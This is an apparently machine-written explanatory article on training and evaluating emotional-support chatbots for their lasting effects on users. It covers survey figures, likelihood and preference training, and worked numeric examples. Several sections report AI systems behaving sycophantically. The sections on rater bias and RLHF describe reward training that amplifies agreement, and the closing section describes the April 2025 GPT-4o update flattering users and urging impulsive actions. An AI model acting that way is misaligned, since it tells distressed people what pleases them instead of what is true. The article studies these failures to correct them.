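# Training and evaluating dialogue systems for their lasting effects on users' emotions

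## Emotional conversations with AI and the time scales on which they are judged

A dialogue system is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are general-purpose assistants, which people mostly use to look things up, draft text or plan tasks. Some people also talk to them about grief, quarrels and hard personal choices. A good reply is hard to define in those conversations because its effects on the person continue after the conversation ends. A comforting answer may leave someone calmer tonight but no better off next week, and an uncomfortable answer may upset them at first but help them later. Research on training and evaluating dialogue systems for these lasting effects combines methods from machine learning with measurements from psychology.

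### How developers build a dialogue system

A modern dialogue system is built around a language model, a large neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers usually train it in three stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, on an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of conversations with replies they want it to imitate. Both stages are forms of likelihood training, in which each adjustment makes the text in the dataset more probable under the model. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a person or a program scores them, and the adjustment makes high-scoring replies more probable.

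A few terms from this last stage recur throughout the subject. A *turn* is one user message and the system's reply to it. The *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply in a given conversation. A *reward* is a number that training tries to increase, and the choice of reward largely determines the resulting policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common version of this stage, raters choose the reply they prefer from several candidates. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that this works well where a rater can judge success immediately, such as whether an explanation is clear or code runs, but they doubt that it works for advice about a marriage.

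Learning from real people is slow and expensive, and researchers don't want to test bad replies on people who are grieving. They therefore often train against a *simulated user*, a second language model told to play a person with a problem and, in many set-ups, to report how that person feels after each reply. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026), a recent example, rewards emotional relief and cognitive growth separately, on the view that a system can soothe someone without helping them think. A simulated user is cheap and can be used for any number of conversations, but the person it plays has no life between them, so there is no following week to report on unless a developer invents one.

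### How many people use AI this way

In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 10% reported using chatbots for emotional support (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Only about half of those surveyed used chatbots at all, so the share among users is closer to one in five. Among all adults under 30, including those who don't use chatbots, the share is also one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots For Mental Health* describes two surveys by the research institute RAND, in which the share of adolescents and young adults who asked chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from around 13% in early 2025 to 19% that November.

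Estimates are higher when surveys ask broader questions or cover narrower populations. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. Of those who used such systems at least weekly, 31% turned to them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, a category that included help with important decisions. According to eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put the share of people using AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction at one in three, with nearly 10% doing so weekly and 4% daily. The one-in-three figure includes people who did so only once. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI sought some help with mental health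 from it, rising to almost half among those with severe psychological distress.

Counts of messages give quite a different picture. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimated that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025 and that more than 70% of its use was unrelated to work, but that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes that figure and reports the same gap within a single group of 625 active ChatGPT users. Only 20.2% of them said they had never used AI for social purposes, but just 3.2% of the conversations collected in the study concerned relationships or personal reflection.

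The share of users who have emotional conversations and the share of messages that are emotional can differ widely without contradicting each other. Suppose someone sends a hundred messages in a month, ninety-eight about spreadsheets and recipes and two about a failing relationship. A survey of users would count that person as having emotional conversations, though only 2% of their messages are emotional. The same gap appears in the most worrying cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, but only 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the system. The share of users is the better guide to how many people a harmful pattern of replies could reach, while the share of messages, which is small, is better for estimating how much of a training dataset such conversations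 will fill.

An apparent rise in emotional conversations can also come from a change in definition. In 2025 Anthropic reported that people turned to Claude for emotional support and personal advice in 2.9% of conversations, a figure repeated in BusinessGhana's *Low usage of AI for companionship*. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a share of roughly 6%, but it counted anyone asking what they should do in their personal life, and more than half of those conversations concerned health or careers. Relationships accounted for 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of all the conversations sampled. Topic labels probably also miss some emotional conversations, because people do not always set out to discuss their feelings. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) says emotional support often arises by accident in the middle of a task, as when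 a user asks for help with an email to a manager, mentions being miserable at work, and gets sympathy along with the draft.

### Four time scales

One can judge the effect of an emotional conversation with an AI after a single reply, at the end of the conversation, days later or months later. The quantities to measure differ at each point, and the later ones are harder to observe.

| Time scale | What one can measure | Who is in a position to observe it |
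|---|---|---|
| The reply | Momentary affect; preference for this reply over another | The user, or a rater reading the exchange |
| The conversation | Relief between the first message and the last | The user, or software that reads the transcript |
| The following days | Mood, regret, what the person went on to do | Someone who contacts the user again |
| The following months | Well-being, loneliness, emotional dependence | Researchers who repeat questionnaires and have a comparison group |

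*Momentary affect* is how good or bad a person feels when asked. Relief by the end of a conversation is a change in affect over perhaps twenty minutes, and there is some evidence that it is common. An Anthropic study covered in Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) found that the sentiment people express often becomes more positive as a conversation with Claude goes on. This is weak evidence about how they feel, because people tend to say thank you at the end of a conversation and those who feel worse may leave.

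*Well-being* is how a person's life is going over weeks or longer, by their own report or by measures of functioning such as sleep, work and relationships. Anderson and colleagues use the word similarly, to mean the longer-run functioning and life outcomes that an interaction supports. The outcomes they list to look for include reduced regret, progress toward goals and more accurate beliefs. Loneliness, the felt lack of connection with other people, is narrower and can change even when general mood does not.

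*Emotional dependence* is distress at being without the system, or a felt need for it. It is easy to confuse with harm. In May 2026 the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI for social or emotional purposes. It found that 51% agreed that talking to AI helped them feel better when stressed or upset, and 38% agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with it. Someone might say the same about losing a harmful habit or a good friend. OpenAI sets a higher threshold for dependence, which is signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. That definition already includes some harm, whereas a felt need may or may not be harmful. Treating dependence and well-being separately lets researchers ask how often dependence lowers well-being.

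Experiments suggest that these quantities do differ. In a trial by Zhao and colleagues, participants gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Compared with the one-day break, the two-week break reduced loneliness by about a tenth of a standard deviation and had no detectable effect on emotional state. Differences in participants' sense of competence and autonomy appeared only in a follow-up survey two weeks after the break ended, so a study that stopped on the last day of the break would have missed them. The trial helps show when to measure effects, but it provides little evidence about which replies are good, because most participants used ChatGPT for practical work and the trial removed AI altogether instead of changing how it replied.

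In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants exchanged about a dozen messages with an AI or a human partner, then rated how positive and negative they felt. They also said whom they would want to talk to about a significant emotional experience in the future. The AI gave better support only to people who had chosen it, but the conversation shifted preferences about future partners even among people who had not. Such a shift doesn't affect a person's mood that night, but if it lasts, it could matter a good deal to their friendships a year later.

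### When the time scales disagree

This also happens outside AI. Anderson and colleagues give the examples of an athlete whose training session hurts but who is proud of the result, and a smoker who enjoys the cigarette but despises the habit. They add that people get used to things, so even a real improvement in mood may fade without any lasting change.

A conversation's immediate effect on someone's emotions can also differ from its lasting one. A man who has fallen out with his sister can spend an evening being told that she was unreasonable, and go to bed feeling vindicated but still estranged from her. If he instead rehearses the phone call he has been putting off, he may sleep badly but feel better by the weekend because he made the call. Grief is a harder case. Talking about someone who has died can bring on tears that a tactful change of subject would have prevented, and it is not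 obvious that the tears count against the conversation.

Short-term and long-term judgments of a conversation often agree. A person in a panic needs to calm down, and doing so is also good for them a week later. Discomfort is not a sign of quality, since many blunt replies hurt people without helping them later. The problem is only that an immediate measurement cannot show whether comfort will last.

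### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a user has been seeing someone for two months. The partner is warm in person but slow to answer messages, and has never said what the relationship is. Every few evenings, the user tells the system about the latest message and asks whether the partner is losing interest. The system could reply in one of two ways.

In reply A, the system reassures the user that their partner is probably just busy and that the message sounds affectionate. In reply B, it asks what the user has actually noticed changing and what they want from the relationship.

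Suppose researchers could measure mood on a scale from 0 to 100 and compare each user with an otherwise identical one who received no reply. In this invented example, reply A raises mood by 8 points immediately but makes no difference a week later. Reply B raises it by 2 points immediately and by 6 a week later, perhaps because the user has meanwhile had a frank talk with the partner.

Reply A wins by 6 points if mood is measured tonight, but reply B wins by 6 if it is measured next week. If both measurements count, the result depends on how they are weighted. With weight *w* on tonight's mood and 1 − *w* on next week's, reply A scores 8*w* and reply B scores 2*w* + 6(1 − *w*), which is 6 − 4*w*. A scores higher when *w* is above one half, B scores higher when it is below, and they tie at 4 points each when it is exactly one half.

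Two measurements also leave out the days between them, so the same readings can fit different total effects. If both effects change in a straight line over the week, each reply adds 28 point-days (a point-day is one point of mood held for one day). If the lift from A is instead gone by the following evening, A adds only 4 point-days, while B still adds 28.

Measuring only immediate effects is even more misleading when users keep coming back. A user who returns on seven evenings and hears reply A each time produces seven readings of +8. A user who hears reply B, talks to the partner and stops asking produces one or two readings of +2. Adding up immediate effects can thus favour the reply that leaves the question open. The invented mood scores also don't measure dependence. Either user might end the month unable to answer a text message without consulting the system first.

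Anthropic found real conversations of this kind by using an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts do not justify. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. One common form was helping people read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness at their request. In another conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model, changed its answer back and forth after the user objected. Claude Opus 4.7 said that the texts were not clingy but that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the conversation, which is closer to reply B. Anthropic had only the transcripts, so we don't know whether that user felt better a week later. It names interviews with people after they have received guidance as a way to find out.

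## Training a model to predict human replies

Likelihood training is the simplest way to build a supportive dialogue system, because it needs only conversations in which people supported one another, without ratings or simulated users. The model learns to imitate the supporters' replies, whether or not those replies helped.

### The likelihood objective

Let *x* be a conversation up to the user's latest message, and let *y* be the reply that a human supporter wrote next. The reply consists of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The likelihood objective for this one reply is

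L(θ) = log π(*y*₁ | *x*) + log π(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log π(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

Here π is the policy, and θ is the set of numbers in the model that training adjusts. Each term is the logarithm of the probability the model gives one token, given the conversation and the earlier tokens of the reply. Suppose the reply is "That sounds hard" and the model gives its three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The whole reply has probability 0.08, so L is log 0.08, or about −2.53. Raising any of the three probabilities moves L towards zero, its highest possible value.

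Training raises the total of L over all replies in the dataset. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, minimise an equivalent loss, the negative average of the same sums.

No term in L depends on how the user felt afterwards. If two datasets contained identical messages, but the users in one all felt better a week later and the users in the other all felt worse, L would be the same for both and training would produce the same model. The user's next message enters the data only as part of *x* for the following reply, so the model learns to respond to the user's reaction but isn't rewarded for causing it. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likens the method to behaviour cloning, in which a system learns from expert demonstrations without an explicit reward.

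### An example with 100 supporters

In an invented example, 100 users each tell a different supporter about a partner who is slow to answer messages. Seventy supporters reassure the user and 30 ask a question. A week later, 28 of the 70 reassured users (40%) and 18 of the 30 who were asked a question (60%) have improved.

Let *p* be the probability that the model reassures. If each kind of reply counts as a single option, likelihood training maximises 70 log *p* + 30 log(1 − *p*), which peaks where 70/*p* = 30/(1 − *p*), at *p* = 0.7. The model then reassures 70% of users and asks the other 30% a question, and 46% improve, the same as with the supporters it copied. If it always gave the most probable reply, it would reassure everyone and only 40% would improve.

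An obvious remedy is to train only on the conversations that ended well, which is called outcome-filtered imitation. That leaves 46 conversations, and the supporter reassured in 28 of them. The model now reassures about 61% of the time and asks about 39%, and about 48% of users improve, up from 46%. The gain is small because reassurance, though it usually fails, was so common that it still accounts for most of the successes. In general, the gain equals the variance of the success rate across replies divided by its mean, which here is 0.0084/0.46, or about 0.018.

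A developer could repeat the process by letting the filtered model talk to new users and filtering those conversations too. Each round multiplies the odds of reassurance by two thirds, so its share falls to 51% after two rounds and about 4% after ten. However, every round needs new conversations with measured outcomes. Always asking would give a 60% success rate immediately, but discovering this requires comparing the success rates of asking and reassuring, which likelihood training doesn't do.

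### When supporters choose replies according to distress

The 60% figure assumes that the users who heard a question were otherwise like those who heard reassurance. Suppose instead that the supporters could tell who was very upset and mostly reassured those users. The totals in this table are the same as before.

| User | Supporter's reply | Conversations | Users who improved |
|---|---|---|---|
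| Very upset | Reassurance | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Very upset | Question | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Mildly upset | Reassurance | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| Mildly upset | Question | 20 | 16 (80%) |

If these rates hold for everyone in each group, always asking a question would help 12 of the 60 very upset users and 32 of the 40 mildly upset ones. That is 44% of all users, slightly worse than copying the supporters. The best rule is to reassure the very upset users and ask the others a question, which would help 50%. Questions looked better overall because supporters mostly asked them of people who were likely to improve anyway. This is an example of confounding, because distress influenced both the reply and the outcome.

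Filtering by outcome also changes the mix of users in the dataset. Very upset users account for 60 of the original 100 conversations but only 17 of the 46 that ended well, so the filtered model has the least training data on the users who most need help.

If distress shows in the text, a developer can at least compare replies to users who seem similarly distressed. Often, though, the transcript doesn't record the relevant factor. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presents a causal diagram in which unobserved factors, such as personality and personal experience, affect a user's feelings both before and after a reply. If such a factor also influences the supporter's reply but isn't in the transcript, collecting more transcripts won't separate its effect from the reply's, but choosing at random between acceptable replies would.

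### EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv

Researchers first trained fairly small models to predict human replies. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 146 studies from 2020 to May 2024 and describes a shift from models built for one task, such as writing empathetic replies, to general-purpose language models. Two datasets from before this shift show what researchers chose to record.

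EmpatheticDialogues, published in 2019, contains 24,850 short conversations between 810 US crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) asked one worker to describe a situation that matched one of 32 emotion words, such as "proud" or "afraid". That worker then talked about the situation with a second worker, who saw neither the word nor the description. Conversations averaged 4.3 messages. Nobody asked the first worker how they felt at the end of the conversation. This is reasonable for a dataset about recognising feelings, since many of the stories were happy or long past.

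The ESConv dataset, introduced in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), came closer to recording an outcome. The researchers trained crowdworkers to explore a person's problem, comfort them and then suggest action. They accepted only 425 of 5,449 applicants as supporters. Before each message, the supporter picked one of eight strategies, such as asking questions, reassurance, self-disclosure or making suggestions. The first version has 1,053 conversations, which lasted 23 minutes on average, and Zhu and colleagues used a later version with 1,300. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) cautions that the supporters were trained peers, not professional or crisis counsellors.

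Help-seekers rated the intensity of their negative emotion from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation, and the average fell from 4.04 to 2.14. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the support worked. This evidence is weaker than it looks because there was no comparison group and an improvement of at least one point was one of the criteria for including a conversation in the dataset. Conversations without that improvement could still qualify, but the researchers re-checked their ratings, judged that most of these help-seekers had misread the scale, and revised and included 92% of 130 such cases. The researchers also did not contact the help-seekers again a week later.

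Training on ESConv is therefore already a loose form of imitation filtered by outcome, where the outcome is measured minutes after the last message. The ratings affect which conversations are in the training data, but the likelihood objective doesn't use them, so a supporter's worst reply in an included conversation counts as much as the best one.

### Perplexity and word overlap

The usual automatic scores measure how well a model matches the recorded replies. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, and lower is better. For "That sounds hard" it is e^(2.53/3), or about 2.3, as if the model had been choosing among 2.3 equally likely words each time. Perplexity measures the same thing as the likelihood objective, so it also doesn't measure whether a reply helps the user. In the first version of the example, a model that always asked a question would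 help the most users, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to 70 of the 100 recorded replies.

Overlap scores compare the wording of a model's reply with that of the recorded reply, called the reference. BLEU measures how many of the model's words and short phrases also occur in the reference, with a penalty for replies that are too short. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two share in the same order. Suppose a user's mother has died and the reference is "I am so sorry. What was she like?" The reply "I am so sorry. What was the date?" shares six of its eight words with the reference. Most people would prefer to receive "Grief has no deadline. Would you tell me about her?", but that reply shares no words with the reference.

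When many replies are acceptable, a low overlap score may only mean that the model chose a different one. Tan and colleagues add that the recorded reply may not have been good support in the first place. Experiments bear this out:

- Rashkin and colleagues tried adding a predicted emotion label to the model's input. Average BLEU dropped from 6.27 to 4.36, but human ratings of empathy hardly moved, from 3.25 to 3.16 out of 5.
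- Liu and colleagues compared a model that first chose a strategy with one that did not. The first had slightly lower BLEU, but people who talked to both preferred its support in 51 of 100 comparisons and the other's in 34, a difference significant only at the 10% level.
- In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 12.5 on the single-word version of BLEU, against 16.5 or more for fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters. GPT-5's replies also differed far more in length from the references, so the scores show mainly that it doesn't write like an ESConv crowdworker.

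Word overlap with human replies can rise while some ratings of quality fall. In *DecoupledESC*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ESConv. Single-word BLEU, which measures this overlap, rose from 12.4 to 15.8. Another language model rated the replies on a five-point scale. Fluency fell from 4.35 to 3.31 and empathy from 2.36 to 2.22, while helpfulness rose from 1.76 to 2.06.

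### Generic replies and premature advice

Likelihood training tends to make a model produce stock phrases. "I'm sorry to hear that" is a plausible reply to thousands of different messages, whereas the probability of a more specific reply is split among many possible wordings. A system that favours its most probable output will therefore often choose the stock phrase.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such faults in models fine-tuned on ESConv. Three psychologists labelled examples of common errors, and a language model used these to classify the rest. Of the 11,887 faulty replies that the researchers collected for further training, 4,371 lacked empathy, 3,916 were template responses and 3,600 tried to shift the person's emotion too early. A separate check of a model's choice of strategy, on four samples of 500 replies, suggests that it gave advice too early. The model chose to make suggestions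 391 times, compared with 310 times for the human supporters, and chose to affirm or reassure 209 times, compared with 327 for the supporters.

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, criticize training on a single "gold" reply because it cannot show how one strategy compares with another at the same point in a conversation. They instead trained on preferences between strategies at each turn, which beat ordinary fine-tuning on three models.

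Premature advice is also common in assistants trained with much more than a likelihood objective, so that objective can't be the whole explanation. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, advise simulated caregivers who had just learned of a relative's dementia diagnosis. All four started solving problems before exploring the situation. In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of mental health support over repeated contacts, about 21% of an assistant's recommendations came too early for the user's stage of recovery. Stock reassurance can also persist after reinforcement learning. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) saw it in models that did not reason before replying.

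### Fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* compares fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same task. With simulated users, the base model scored 58.9 for improvement in the user's state, two fine-tuning methods scored 57.5 and 56.5, and four reinforcement learning methods scored between 60.6 and 79.1. When the researchers changed how the simulated users' needs shifted, the fine-tuned models dropped to about 42, below the base model's 51.6.

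The order was different on a benchmark of real counselling dialogues, where the fine-tuned models scored 2.74 and 2.64 out of 5 for overall quality. They beat the base model (2.34) and two of the reinforcement learning methods (2.27 and 2.26), but the other two reinforcement learning methods scored higher (2.96 and 3.11). The simulated scores deserve less weight because the same simulator supplied the winning method's rewards. The counselling benchmark rates the quality of replies but doesn't measure how people fared afterwards.

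Other comparisons show that reinforcement learning does not necessarily add information about the user. Zhu and colleagues rewarded a fine-tuned model for matching the human supporter's strategies, so the reward still favoured imitation, but of strategies instead of words. In one of their two set-ups, exact matches rose from 29.6% to 33.5%, while BLEU fell slightly. In *CARE* (2025), which also used ESConv, adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning changed none of eight scores by more than 1.7 points.

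*RLSR* (2025) took its reward from the fine-tuning data itself, to train a model to follow general instructions rather than give emotional support. The resulting model won 26.3% of comparisons on a standard test, against 21.0% for a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. So some of the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from training a model on its own replies. This training improves lasting effects on users only if the reward measures those effects or something that predicts them.

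### What likelihood training supplies

Likelihood training on huge amounts of text makes a model fluent, and fine-tuning on a small set of supportive conversations can then improve a weak model considerably. Rashkin and colleagues started with a model trained on 1.7 billion Reddit conversations. Human raters gave its replies 2.31 out of 5 for empathy. An hour of fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues raised that to 3.25, while human replies scored 4.19. In tests by Liu and colleagues, people preferred a chatbot fine-tuned on ESConv to the original in 73 of 100 comparisons and preferred the original in 20. The fall in Llama's rating suggests that gains in fluency are less certain for recent models, which already write well.

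Likelihood training also teaches a model a range of strategies and, to some extent, when to use them. The fine-tuned chatbot used each strategy at about the same points in a conversation as the human supporters did, and people preferred it, 56 to 36, to a version that picked strategies at random. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning also made recent models less prone to over-use some strategies relative to others, cutting their measure of this bias from 1.03 to 0.26 for Llama and from 2.17 to 0.31 for Alibaba's Qwen.

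This range matters for later training because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes produces. If its replies never include questions, training can't reinforce them, even when they would help. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026) fine-tunes first to give reinforcement learning a stable start, and *Echo-N1* (2025), which trains an AI companion, describes fine-tuning as the linguistic and emotional foundation for what follows. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that such methods mainly imitate observed replies and offer little control over a long conversation, but credits them with improving style and helpfulness.

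### Whether a large model learns consequences anyway

A large language model's training text includes many accounts of how conversations affected people later. People return to forums to report how a phone call went, novels follow the effects of a quarrel for years, and textbooks describe which replies tend to help. A model that predicts such text well must have learned something about the consequences of what people say, so one might expect its replies to have good lasting effects without specific training.

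The premise is plausible, and RLVER relies on a similar one, since its simulated user has to forecast how a person would feel after each reply. But RLVER trains a separate model, and the forecasts change that model's behaviour only because the researchers use them as a reward.

A model can predict the effects of a reply without choosing replies for their effects. Suppose the model in the first version of the example has learned from other text that 40% of users improve after reassurance and 60% after a question. It can give those rates correctly when asked. But if it is asked to continue the conversation as the supporter, it will still reassure the user 70% of the time, because that is how often supporters do so, and any other mix of replies would lower the likelihood.

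Asking the model for the reply from a conversation after which the user improved may not close the gap. A pure predictor would choose each reply with the probability that it was used, given that the user improved. By Bayes' rule, that probability is 28/46 for reassurance, which produces the same 61/39 mix as filtering, so about 48% of users again improve. Reaching 60% requires comparing the forecasts for the two replies and choosing the reply with the better forecast.

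Current assistants can make such comparisons when they reason before replying, and training can encourage them to act on the result. Developers should then need less outcome data, because the assistants have already learned from text. They will still need some, because written accounts are confounded in the same way as the table. If very upset people mostly receive reassurance, stories in which someone was reassured will end badly more often, even where reassurance was the better reply.

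## Rewarding one reply at a time

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or preference training, uses comparisons between replies, which likelihood training lacks. Whether users are better off a week later therefore depends on what raters can judge when they choose between replies.

### How choices become a reward

A model writes far too many replies during training for people to score them all. Developers therefore train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which replies raters would choose. The usual formula comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons:

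P(A beats B) = σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *x* is the conversation so far and *r* is the score that the reward model gives a reply. Two replies with equal scores are each chosen half the time. A reply that scores 1 point higher than the other is chosen 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher is chosen 88% of the time. For each recorded choice, training reduces −log σ(*r*(*x*, chosen) − *r*(*x*, rejected)), which is close to zero when the chosen reply already scores much higher.

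In the earlier example, reply A reassures the user about the partner and reply B asks a question. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer A. The difference in scores that best fits these preferences is log(70/30), which puts A about 0.85 points above B.

Only the difference between the two scores matters, since adding ten points to both leaves the probability unchanged. Scores from different conversations are therefore not comparable. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem this caused at Meta, where the team trained a model to play characters in social chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Longer conversations tended to score lower, so picking the lowest-scoring conversations for further training gave the team about four times too many role-play and romantic ones.

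### Maximising the reward

The developer next adjusts the policy to raise its average score. A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those it has seen, so developers also penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, already includes such a penalty. The quantity to maximise is

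average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model. The KL term (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)) over the new policy's replies. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

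The best possible policy has a simple form. It multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(*r*/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Take the likelihood-trained model from the earlier example, which reassures 70% of users. In that example, 40% of users improve after reassurance and 60% after a question. If raters prefer reassurance by 70 to 30, training has these effects:

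| Penalty weight β | Users the model reassures | Users who improve within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 46% |
| 1 | 84% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 40% |

As the model gets better at satisfying the raters, fewer users improve. The raters' choices determine how training changes the model, and the penalty only limits the size of that change.

The penalty guards against a different problem: the reward model may mispredict what people like. In one of Nie and colleagues' releases, for example, the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, but a measure of how much people used the product fell by 2.9%. The team afterwards tried to keep that win rate below 65%. In the table above, by contrast, the reward model predicts the raters' judgments perfectly.

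### Why each reply counts as the last

In most reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation for the next action, and training maximises a return, *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ and so on, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Lambert points out that standard preference training has no such changes of state. Prompts come from a fixed dataset, and the model's reply doesn't influence the next prompt. Each episode is one prompt and one reply, so the return is just *r*₁.

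*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this arrangement in the method behind ChatGPT, where the episode ends once the reward model scores the reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, notes that many methods treat prompts as independent of one another. Nie and colleagues took a similar approach with real conversations. They kept the history fixed and trained only the final reply, so they did not have to simulate the rest of the conversation. They list better training over several turns as one of the open problems.

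If the user from the example comes back the next evening with the same worry, that message is treated as another prompt. The model can read the earlier conversation, but training doesn't account for whether the previous night's reply helped bring the user back.

A rater who knew how each reply would turn out could choose B. *r*₁ would then reflect the consequences, and training on single replies would favour B too. But *r*₁ often doesn't reflect the consequences, for three reasons that each need a different remedy.

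### Three faults with different remedies

Often the rater can't foresee what a reply will lead to. Neither the rater nor the user knows whether the partner is busy or losing interest, so choosing A may be an honest mistake. Adding more raters won't correct a mistake they all share. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs and found that unanimous judgments gave a much clearer test of a reward model. But three people can agree on which reply is more engaging without knowing what will happen next week. The remedy is information about consequences, such as feedback people give once they know how things turned out.

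A reply can also change the judgment of the person rating it. Suppose the system tells a user, without evidence, that their partner's messages show deep attachment. A user who believes this will rate the reply highly, and may well do so a week later, so delaying the rating doesn't solve the problem. The remedy is a judgment that the reply could not have influenced, such as a check against facts or a rating from someone who isn't emotionally involved. An outside rater is harder to sway but usually knows less about the user's life, so they can be worse at predicting how the reply will affect the user.

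Even perfect raters can't help if the reward leaves out the user's later state. Suppose they correctly score each reply's immediate benefit as 8 points for A and 2 for B. B's 6-point benefit next week still earns nothing. The remedy is to reward a reply for how the user is doing later. Adding up the immediate ratings of later replies would not achieve this, because A would earn its points again each time the user came back for reassurance.

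Rewarding a system for later ratings can also strengthen its incentive to change the user's judgment, because a user who becomes easier to please will rate later replies more highly. A developer who wants to reward later outcomes therefore needs measurements that the system can't easily influence.

### When training amplifies agreement

Raters tend to favour agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of preference data in which replies that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on such a preference makes a model agree more. Weak optimisation increases agreement when agreeing replies score higher on average than replies that correct the user, while under strong optimisation a few agreeing replies with very high scores can be enough.

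The shift also depends on the starting model. With β = 1, the raters in the example raise the share of reassurance from 70% to 84%. A model that started at 1% would reach only 2.3%.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is using factual questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others. So preference training reduces sycophancy in many cases, at least where there is a correct answer. It is harder for a rater to check whether a partner is losing interest.

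They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreeing with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. They have proved that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they have not tested it. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement when users only hint at their views. They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message rates the replies, as happens when users click a thumbs-up button.

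### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added a reward of that kind to the training of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no dedicated test for it before release. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

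By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

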